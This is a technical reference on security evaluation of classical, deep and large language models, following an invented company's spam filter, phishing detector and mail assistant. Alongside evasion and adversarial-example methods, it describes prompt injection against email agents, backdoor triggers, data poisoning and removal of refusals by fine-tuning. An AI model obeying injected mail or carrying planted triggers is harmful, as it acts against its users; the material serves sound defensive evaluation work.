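# Security evaluation of machine learning, deep learning and large language models across the AI life cycle

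## The attacker, the three model types and the stages of the life cycle

A security evaluation of an AI system is a test or review of how well the system withstands a deliberate attacker with stated goals, knowledge and access. Early research dealt with simple classifiers, especially spam filters. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) date the sharp rise in interest to the first papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a deep neural network give wrong answers. Evaluators now apply the same idea to chatbots and to assistants that read documents and act on them.

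These systems need their own security evaluations because they learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit the examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the model before it is deployed. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, note that conventional software does not have this vulnerability because it does not learn from training data. An evaluator therefore has to consider both the type of model and the stage of the life cycle at which an attacker gains access.

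### What a security evaluation measures

To measure accuracy, a developer sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest and counts the errors on the part set aside. This predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble the data already collected. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption. An attacker deliberately breaks it by studying the classifier and producing inputs unlike the collected data. They instead propose a "what-if" analysis, in which the evaluator simulates an attack, puts the altered inputs into the test set and measures performance again.

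Biggio and colleagues trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000 by date. Four filters used logistic regression and four used a linear support vector machine. Both methods add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a threshold. The vocabularies ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 words. On unaltered mail the eight filters were about equally accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one over another. Biggio and colleagues then let a simulated spammer insert innocent words and disguise suspicious ones. After 30 to 50 such changes per message, depending on the filter, all the spam got through. The simulated spammer knew every weight, which few real spammers do, so this result is a worst case.

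Robustness to accidental noise is also different from robustness to an attacker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with an example from communications. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check whether static on the line has changed anything. But a person who alters the message can recompute the checksum to match, so guarding against tampering requires an authentication code, which nobody can compute without a secret key. The same distinction applies to spam filters. Random typing errors will mostly hit words that matter little to the filter, while a spammer misspells the words that matter most, so a filter can pass a test with random errors and still let the spammer's messages through.

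Safety testing is harder to separate from security testing because researchers disagree about what "safety" means. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and AI security as resilience against intentional attack. On their definitions, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical system can keep its data secure but give biased advice. They acknowledge a broader usage, such as that of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use among safety risks. There is also a practical reason to keep the two kinds of test separate. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that measures that reduce accidental harm may not be robust against an adversary, so a good safety result cannot replace a security result.

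A system that nobody has broken into can still give a harmful answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering separate parts in its incident-response guidance, one for attacks on AI systems and one for misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some cases fall under both headings. A jailbreak, an input that makes a large language model break its developer's rules, may lead to a safety harm, but it belongs in a security evaluation because someone does it deliberately.

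### The threat model

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. An evaluation's threat model is its set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and access.

Security practice sorts attackers' goals into three kinds. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, as when a phishing message passes for a genuine one. An attack on availability stops other people from using the system as intended; Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that begins to block legitimate mail. An attack on confidentiality obtains something the owner meant to keep private, such as training records or the model's weights. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this last goal privacy and adds a fourth for generative models, misuse, in which the attacker gets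 around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Goals also differ in how targeted they are, from delivering a single message to a particular director to delivering any spam anywhere.

Attackers range from white-box, who know the training data, the model's design and its settings, to black-box, who know almost nothing and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box covers everything between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical. Evaluators still assume white-box knowledge because they want to know the worst case and whether a defence survives an attacker who knows about it (an adaptive attack). A black-box attacker may also gain much of a white-box attacker's knowledge through model extraction, which means copying all or part of a model by querying it.

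An attacker's access consists of the parts of the system they can control or query. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as permission to send queries. They treat the labels on training examples separately, since some attackers can add an example to the data but cannot choose how others label it. For generative models, they add control over resources, meaning the web pages, documents or messages that a system will read while it works.

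The spam experiment shows how a complete threat model turns into a test. The attacker's goal is to get as much spam as possible past the filter. She knows the vocabulary, the weights and the threshold. She can alter her own messages, though not the training data or anybody else's mail, and she may change at most *n* words in each. Write *x*ᵢ = 1 if word *i* occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, *w*ᵢ for the weight of that word and *w*₀ for a constant. The filter computes

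*g*(*x*) = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

and lets the message through if *g*(*x*) is below zero. The attacker's best strategy follows directly. She goes down the list of words from the largest weight to the smallest, regardless of sign, disguises each word that counts against her, inserts each missing word that counts in her favour, and stops after *n* changes. The evaluator repeats the test for larger and larger *n* and watches how quickly the filter gives way. Any change to the assumptions, say an attacker who has to guess the weights, calls for a new test and may give a different answer.

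### Three types of model in one company's mail

The rest of this reference follows an invented company that handles its incoming mail with three systems.

The first is a spam filter that applies logistic regression to word counts. It represents the classical models: logistic regression, support vector machines and tree ensembles (which combine many small decision trees). These are usually fitted to features that people have chosen, and here the company chose word counts. The model takes in a row of numbers and outputs one score, and its owner can see how much each word contributes to the score. The company trained it on its own mail.

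The company also uses a deep network to check the web pages that messages link to. A deep network is a neural network with many layers that learns its own features from raw data, in this case screenshots. In several detectors of this kind, one network finds the logo on the page and another compares it with a list of known brands. A page that shows a bank's logo at an address that does not belong to the bank is probably fake. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven detectors that classify pages by appearance, including deep networks, on 451,514 real phishing pages. The detectors' performance was 20.7% lower than on curated data.

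Attackers account for only part of that drop. Companies also redesign their sites and logos, so a fixed list of brands goes out of date. But when Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand, they found phishers exploiting the detectors' weak points, often with very little effort. One fake page set Facebook's name in capitals and another typeface. Leaving out the logo defeats a detector that starts by looking for one. The phishers needed no mathematics for this kind of attack, called evasion, in which an attacker changes an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong.

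The company's newest system is an assistant that reads email and can reply. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a very large deep network trained to predict text and then adapted to follow instructions. The company could not have trained this model itself and rents it from a supplier. The model takes in whatever text arrives and produces more text, which the surrounding software may turn into actions such as sending or deleting a message. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of such applications to the model receiving instructions and data through the same channel. An outsider can therefore write a message that the assistant treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The attack can also spread by itself. For example, SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* describes a model that reads an email telling it to send malicious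 emails to everyone in the user's contact list.

How often prompt injection works depends heavily on the attacker. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of real-world email agents, found that stock injection templates had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) of only 4.58% to 8.13%. An attack written specifically for email reached 73.54% across 480 controlled trials. Stock templates compete openly with the assistant's instructions, whereas this attack forged signs that something in the mailbox needed repair and presented the attacker's request as the repair. A tester who tried only the templates would have judged these products fairly secure. The higher figure was reported by the attack's own designers, and it does not measure how often criminals attempt such attacks.

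The three types are nested, since an LLM is a deep network and both belong to machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues instead use two classes, predictive and generative, and put logistic regression in the same class as image-recognising networks; they add that people also use generative models for predictive tasks. In this reference, "type" is shorthand for practical differences in inputs, outputs, size and who did the training. The spam filters in the experiment had one weight for each of 1,000 to 20,000 words, whereas a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, according to one estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite. No one can check that much text for tampering by reading it, and hardly any company could collect it alone.

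### The stages and who can reach them

This report divides a model's life cycle into nine stages: design, data collection, training, adaptation, testing, packaging, deployment, operation and retirement. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) divides it into four phases, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides it into eight. Neither has a separate stage for retirement. The order of the stages is a simplification, because projects move back and forth between them and developers retrain models already in use.

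At the design stage, the developer chooses the task, the type of model and the components. Outsiders are seldom involved in these decisions, but they make the components. Berghoff and colleagues warn that a software framework may contain a backdoor and that the supplier of a pre-trained network may have tampered with it. In a model, a backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

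Many more people can influence the model during data collection. Spammers wrote two thirds of the messages in the public collection from which Biggio and colleagues drew their emails, and any spam filter has to learn from messages that spammers wrote. Labellers and data vendors also have access to the data. An attacker can reach an LLM's training data through the open web. Publishers of some large datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put up her own pages. Poisoning means corrupting training data or feedback so that the model learns what the attacker wants.

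During training, only the people and firms that run the job have access. They can alter the code or the weights directly, which matters most when a developer hands the work to a contractor. More people have access during adaptation. This stage includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and for LLMs it often includes ratings from many people, any of whom may rate dishonestly. A supplier that lets customers fine-tune its model also gives them a way to remove its trained refusals.

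Testing can catch some problems introduced at earlier stages. Berghoff and colleagues explain that poisoning meant to make a model generally worse lowers its accuracy on the test set. But a backdoor is very hard to find this way because ordinary test inputs almost never contain its trigger. Testing itself can also be manipulated, since someone who supplies test examples or leaks them into the training data can make a poor model look good.

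Packaging turns the model into files that others can load. For an LLM, these include the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model works on) and perhaps adapters, which are small add-ons that change the model's behaviour. Anyone who handles the files in transit can swap them. At deployment, the people who connect the model to other software decide what it may read and do, and careless permissions make every later mistake more harmful. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

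Once the system is in operation, the public can reach it. A spammer or phisher doesn't need an account with the company and can reach the system by sending a message to any employee. When the system is retired, outsiders lose this access, but former staff, suppliers or whoever gets the discarded machines may still have copies of the weights, old logs and stored mail.

Researchers have studied some of these stages more than others. The review commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified 100 publications up to February 2024. Of these, 22 specifically covered data collection and preparation, 19 model development, 10 validation, and 7 distribution and maintenance. The smaller number of publications on the later stages does not mean that attackers ignore them.

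The company also has different access to each of its three systems. It can inspect every stage of the spam filter's life cycle. Its phishing detector probably started from a network that somebody else had trained, and the supplier handled almost everything before deployment for the LLM. More generally, Mauri and Damiani point out that the organisation using a model may be unable to reach much of what an attacker can.

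### Type against stage

The table gives one typical attack for each combination in the company's mail. The cells are illustrations; most could hold several others.

| Stage | Spam filter (classical model) | Phishing detector (deep network) | Mail assistant (LLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The team adopts a tampered machine-learning library | The team picks a ready-trained network with a backdoor | The team picks a base model that an attacker published for the purpose |
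| Data collection | Spammers fill spam with everyday words, so that the filter later blocks honest mail | Fake pages with a small trigger mark enter the data under the label "genuine" | An attacker buys lapsed web domains whose pages feed the training data |
| Training | An insider alters the training code | A contractor who runs the training plants a backdoor | An insider adds documents with a hidden trigger |
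| Adaptation | Hijacked accounts report spam as "not spam" | An attacker gets a false entry into the list of known brands | Dishonest raters teach the model a phrase that unlocks forbidden answers |
| Testing | Wrongly labelled test mail hides a weakness | A backdoor passes because no test image contains the trigger | Test questions leak into the training data and inflate the score |
| Packaging | Someone replaces the model file | Someone replaces the weights with a backdoored copy | Someone tampers with the tokenizer or an adapter |
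| Deployment | An exposed scoring service lets spammers try out drafts | An exposed service lets a rival copy the network by querying it | A malicious plug-in gets access to the whole mailbox |
| Operation | Evasion by inserted and misspelt words | Evasion by a missing or restyled logo | Prompt injection in an incoming message |
| Retirement | A leftover copy reveals whose mail was in the training data (membership inference) | A discarded machine still holds the weights | Old logs and stored memories expose private mail |

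Some rows differ little across the three model types. For example, a replaced file poses much the same problem in all three, and checking that the file is the one the developer signed would help with each. The attacks in the operation row have less in common. Knowing how to get spam past a filter by misspelling words teaches a tester little about using forged repair notices against an assistant. A single attack may also span more than one row. To use a backdoor planted through the training data, the attacker has to get the trigger into the data and later into an input. These two steps may be years apart and monitored by different organisations.

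Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of system, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, without ranking these criteria. Other writers hold that the life cycle should weigh more than the model type. "Weigh more" can mean several things, which a later section discusses. An assessor with limited time may learn only one fact about an unfamiliar system before deciding what to test, and so has to choose between asking what type of model it is and asking at which stage an attacker could reach it.

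## Evaluating classical machine-learning models

Classical models are simple enough that an assessor can often calculate the smallest change to an input that would let an attacker evade them. This is much harder for a deep network. The assessor cannot determine from the model alone how difficult it would be to make that change in a real email or program.

### The security evaluation curve

Biggio and colleagues present a classifier's security as a curve instead of a single number. The horizontal axis shows the attacker's strength, for instance how many words a spammer may change in each message. The vertical axis shows the classifier's performance against an attacker of that strength. At the left end the attacker can change nothing, so that point shows the classifier's accuracy in an ordinary test.

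The designer goes through four steps for each attack she considers realistic:

1. She specifies the threat model and works out the attacker's best strategy from it.
2. She states what the attack does to the data. In the spam experiment it alters only the spam in the test set.
3. She builds training and test sets to match, replacing each spam message with its altered version.
4. She trains the classifier on one set and measures its performance on the other, then allows the attacker more changes and measures again.

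Because of the second step, the same procedure also covers attacks on training data, such as the poisoning of support vector machines.

Suppose a spam message scores +2.0 and the filter blocks everything above 0. The spammer may add three words with weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6. These lower the score to 1.2, then 0.5, then −0.1, so the message passes.

The evaluator repeats this over many messages to get a curve. Suppose the spammer has two more words, with weights of −0.5 and −0.4, and sends five messages that score 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 before she adds any words.

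| Words added to each message | Total reduction in score | Messages still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0% |

The last column plotted against the first is the security evaluation curve.

The table assumes a fixed threshold, but a filter's owner can lower it to catch more spam, which also blocks more honest mail. Biggio and colleagues therefore put a different measure on the vertical axis. They recorded the share of spam caught at every threshold that blocks at most 10% of honest mail, then took the area under the resulting graph. The area is zero when all the spam gets through at every such threshold. By this measure, the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven at every attack strength, although all eight had scored similarly without an attack.

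### Distance to a linear boundary

For a linear model with features that vary continuously, a formula gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the two answers. Let **w** be the list of weights, **x** the list of feature values and *b* the constant (*w*₀ in the spam filter). The boundary is the set of points where **w**·**x** + *b* = 0, and the shortest distance to it is

|**w**·**x** + *b*| / ‖**w**‖

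where ‖**w**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The shortest route runs parallel to **w**, because the score changes fastest in that direction. A step of length *t* along it changes the score by *t*‖**w**‖, so the attacker needs *t* = |score| / ‖**w**‖. No attacker can do better, however clever.

In the example, the spammer can change only the three words, so ‖**w**‖ = √(0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36), or about 1.22, and the distance is 2.0 / 1.22, or about 1.64. To follow the shortest route, she would have to insert the first word 1.07 times, the second 0.94 times and the third 0.81 times. She can insert only whole words, and inserting each once moves her √3, or about 1.73. The formula gives a lower limit on how far she must move, which here is close to the actual distance.

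A model's measured robustness also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) used four measures: the number of features changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any one feature. It compared two logistic regression models that told handwritten 2s from 6s, both with an error rate of 1.5%. One put most of its weight on a few pixels, while the other spread its weight more widely. The model that relied on a few pixels was significantly easier to evade, because small changes to those pixels had a large effect on its score.

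### Why one tree is easy to check and many are hard

Many classical models in use are not linear. Boosted trees and other ensembles remain the dominant choice for tabular data, according to *Boundary on the Table* (2025). A decision tree tests single features in sequence until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Its output jumps from one value to another, so the distance formula does not apply.

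The smallest change that alters a prediction is still easy to find exactly for a single tree. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each leaf as a box containing all the inputs that reach it. Suppose a tree classifies a message as honest if its link score is at most 0.5. If the score is higher, the tree classifies the message as honest when its share of capital letters is at most 0.1, and as spam otherwise. A message with a link score of 0.7 and a capitals share of 0.4 is spam. It would reach the first honest box if its link score fell by 0.2, or the second if its capitals share fell by 0.3, so the smallest change that works is 0.2. The evaluator only has to visit each leaf once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

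An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, and a change that moves one tree's output toward the attacker's goal may move another's away from it. The attacker needs a combination of leaves, one from each tree, whose values add up to a wrong answer. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the chosen boxes must overlap for a single input to reach all the leaves. A hundred trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰ combinations. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input to which an ensemble gives a chosen answer is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Chen and colleagues showed that with *K* trees, at most *n* leaves per tree and *d* features, an exact check takes time that grows no faster than the smaller of *n*ᴷ and (2*Kn*)ᵈ. The check is therefore practical when there are few trees or few features.

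Even so, many real ensembles are easier to search than the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues rewrote the search as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and a standard solver found the smallest evading changes to 100 images of digits. The boosted trees and the random forest had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest models to evade by all four measures. A support vector machine with a curved boundary seemed to be the hardest. However, they could attack that model and a neural network only with approximate methods, which may have missed smaller changes, so both models are probably easier to evade than the comparison suggests.

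They then hardened the boosted trees by adding evading examples to the training data in every round, more than 11 million in total. The hardened model was slightly more accurate than before, and an attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade any other model. But it was easier to evade than the original by the other three measures, so an evaluator who counted only changed pixels would have missed the loss of robustness.

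When finding the smallest evading change exactly takes too long, the evaluator can set upper and lower bounds on it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest evading change can be no larger than the one the attack used. A proof that no change below some size can work gives a lower bound, and this is called certified robustness. Chen and colleagues developed a fast method for such proofs and tested it on a 200-tree digit classifier trained to resist attack. For 78% of the test images, the classifier's answer was correct and they proved it would stay correct if no pixel changed by more than 0.2. Each image took 12.6 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the exact solver. The other 22% may be vulnerable, or the method may have failed to find a proof.

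Without a proof, a robustness result depends on the strength of the attack used. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained boosted trees to recognise phishing addresses and summarised each curve by its average height, which they call the Robustness Index. The index was 0.980 under an attack named ZOO, almost the same as the model's accuracy without any attack (0.981), but 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO changes each feature slightly to see how the score responds, but the score is constant inside a leaf's box, and giving ZOO more queries made no difference. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. These are single runs on 300 test examples, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

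### From feature vectors to working emails and programs

The lower figure also warrants caution. Rajhans and Khawarev say that each of the 48 features in their phishing data has two or three possible values, such as yes and no. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are always at least two standard deviations apart, but the attacks moved each feature by at most 0.3 standard deviations, so the altered inputs contained values that no web address can have.

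The lists of numbers that a model receives make up the feature space, and the emails, programs or web addresses they represent make up the problem space. A changed list of numbers matters only if a working email or program can produce it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, and the altered object must still work as intended, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive automatic clean-up such as the removal of unused code.

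These constraints make it difficult to reach a chosen point in feature space. An attacker who wants to change the features **x** by an amount **δ** usually ends up with **x** + **δ** + **η**, where **η** stands for side effects. For example, a harmless function copied into a malicious app may need other code to work, and the detector may flag that code as suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists. A feature-space test can therefore rule out a real attack, provided it allows every change to the features that the attacker could cause. Finding a feature-space attack does not by itself show that a real attack is possible, but it does if the attacker can set every feature freely, as with the pixels of an image.

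Biggio and colleagues tested an identity check that combined a fingerprint with a face by simulating attacks in feature space. They gave the impostor the genuine user's matching score for the faked trait, which assumes a perfect replica, instead of making physical fakes. The system normally accepted 0.1% of impostors, but it accepted 10% with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. This contradicts the common belief that an attacker would have to fake both, though Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect replicas may be too pessimistic. Simulating attacks in feature space is less of a problem for spam, because an attacker can easily add words to an email.

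Feature-space results can also make a model look stronger than it is. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and a hardened version that spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserted them into malware, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs. Every malicious app that their tools could process without an error evaded both detectors, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. The hardened detector forced them to change more features, but a single piece of code adds many features, and the finished apps differed little in size and complexity from those that fooled the original. The hardened version also caught fewer malicious apps before any attack, 4,108 of 5,952 compared with 5,330 for the original.

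### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Malware detectors are still easy to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used automatic generators to alter real Windows malware. EMBER, a public classifier, missed 98.35% of the 44,347 altered files in one collection and 92.20% of the 33,596 in another. This kind of evasion rate counts misclassified files, so an evaluator should also check that the files still do damage.

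The reason is often the same as for spam filters. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro point out in *More Is Never Less* (2026) that linear detectors add up the evidence, so enough harmless content can cancel out the malicious part. In the example, the spam message's +2.0 might come from two words with weights of +1.2 and +0.8. If the filter used only the largest weight in the message, the score would be 1.2 and no added word could lower it. Detectors whose score can never fall when content is added are called monotone, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) uses this property to guarantee robustness. The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a program's score. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%.

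Their own detector, MalSets, largely avoids that loss. It reads the same kind of feature list but uses small neural networks, so it is not a classical model. In tests on Android apps, none of five families of attack evaded it, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the design, but all five could only add content. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers could feasibly remove or disguise parts of a program, but they left such attacks out, and the guarantee does not cover them.

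### A filter that looks weak but is costly to evade

Suppose the company rebuilds its spam filter on the monotone principle, so that added words no longer help the spammer, and reliably corrects misspelt words before scoring them. It keeps one feature that can lower the score, which has a weight of −2.5 and marks messages from people an employee wrote to first. This filter looks very weak in feature space, because changing that one feature takes a message from +2.0 to −0.5 and the curve collapses after a single change. But to make that change, the spammer has to trick an employee into writing to her first or take over the mailbox of somebody the company already writes to.

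The curve is more informative here if its horizontal axis shows the attacker's effort instead of the number of changes. Kantchelian and colleagues' method allows this because it can assign a different effort to changing each feature and look for the evasion that takes the least effort overall. The evaluator might count an added word as a few seconds' work and a hijacked mailbox as several days' work. This fits the view in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) that developers should judge defences by how much harder they make attacks in practice.

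How hard a feature is to fake depends on details outside the model. If the filter checks the mail server's own log, the feature is hard to fake. If it only looks for "Re:" in the subject line, the spammer can fake it by typing three characters, although the weights and the feature-space curve are the same in both cases. A criminal who already controls a supplier's mailbox needs no extra effort to fake the feature, so the evaluator needs a separate curve for her.

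## Evaluating deep neural networks

No simple formula gives the distance from an image to a deep network's decision boundary, because the boundary bends in ways that depend on millions of weights. So evaluators usually search for a harmful change to the image instead of calculating the smallest one. This search is easier than it is for tree ensembles, whose scores change in jumps, because a deep network's score normally varies smoothly with its input. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score.

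### The norm-bounded test

To a network, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let **x** be the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the network. The loss *L* is the quantity that training tries to reduce. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The attacker wants the change **δ** that does the most damage within a limit ε:

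maximise *L*(*f*(**x** + **δ**), *y*) subject to ‖**δ**‖ ≤ ε

The evaluator runs an attack of this kind on every test image and reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack also counts as a failure, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

The norm ‖**δ**‖ measures the size of the change. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number. Image files usually store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often set ε at 8/255, so no value can change by more than eight levels. People can hardly see such a change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance used for linear models in the previous section. An attacker limited by this norm can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

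A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. An attacker can raise the model's score by adding ε to each input number with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each with a negative weight. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the opposite changes lower it by the same amount. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, changing every number by 8/255 in this way moves the score by about 1.9. Close to any one image, a deep network often behaves roughly like a linear model.

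### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). For the ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
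4. Return any number that has gone past the limit to the limit itself. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often dozens of times, and then try again from other starting points.

Suppose one brightness value is 100 and the limit is eight levels, so the value must stay between 92 and 108. The search starts it at 103 and uses steps of two. If the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. By then the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, which would lower the value to 106. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step from 100 to 108 and would miss that reversal.

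PGD is also the basis of the main defence, adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026), an overview of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with stating it as a min-max problem. The attacker looks for the **δ** that maximises the loss (the inner problem), and the developer looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the altered images (the outer problem). In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights. With ten steps of PGD, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

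Against image defences, an algorithm such as PGD takes little compute and does far better than any person could by hand. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) contrasts this with the rest of computer security, where people still devise most of the best attacks. Words cannot be changed by small amounts as pixels can, which is one reason testers of LLMs need other methods.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

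PGD has several settings, such as the step size and the number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the attack weak. People testing their own defence have little incentive to look for better settings. In 2020, Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth is Square Attack, the method of random changes described in the previous section. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the original publications.

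The same researchers run a public leaderboard, also named RobustBench, which applies AutoAttack to every entry. In an example from RobustBench's documentation, one model scores 58% under plain PGD and 54% under a stronger attack. The leaderboard excludes some types of model, including those that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify an image, because such features often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

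The table gives RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results and its best CIFAR-100 result as of April 2026, all for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training as published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
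| CIFAR-100, best entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 network dates from 2024, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. Even so, an attacker can make it fail on more than a quarter of the test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still lists the same two leaders. To save computing time, it used only a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks. This smaller test gave scores about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

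*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher AutoAttack figures, 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. These results are self-reported and do not appear on the April 2026 leaderboard. The experiments also show how much adversarial training depends on data. A smaller version of the model, trained on real images alone, had a robust accuracy of 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When generated images made up 90% of the training mix, robust accuracy rose to 73.77% and ordinary accuracy from 77.16% to 94.40%. A company with a few thousand phishing screenshots could not expect similar results unless it could generate many more realistic ones.

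Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on RobustBench with normally trained ones. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and the limit. The comparison is cleanest on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where Bunzel found a reference figure for the same or the closest standard design for all 30 models. The average loss there was 8.5 points. For a phishing detector, a loss of that size could mean blocking many more genuine pages, so an evaluator should report both ordinary and robust accuracy and compare them with those of an undefended detector.

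### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the network. Suppose the company rounds every brightness value in a screenshot to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing it to the network. The rounding nearly always removes a very small change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the measured robust accuracy is high. But a pixel with a value of 100, which rounds to 96, needs to rise by only five levels to round to 112. The images that fool the network still exist within the limit of eight, and PGD fails to find them. ZOO failed against boosted trees for the same reason.

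The remedy is to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, as if it left the image unchanged, and to apply it again when checking whether the altered image fools the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique, BPDA, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and used it and related methods to break several newly published defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more. The designers of those defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but their attacks were too weak. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective.

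An evaluator can look for signs of gradient masking. An attack that does not use gradients should not succeed more often than one that does, and an attack that takes many small steps should not do worse than one that takes a single large step. If the perturbation limit is large enough for the attacker to replace the whole image, robust accuracy should fall to nearly zero, and if it does not, the attack is not working properly.

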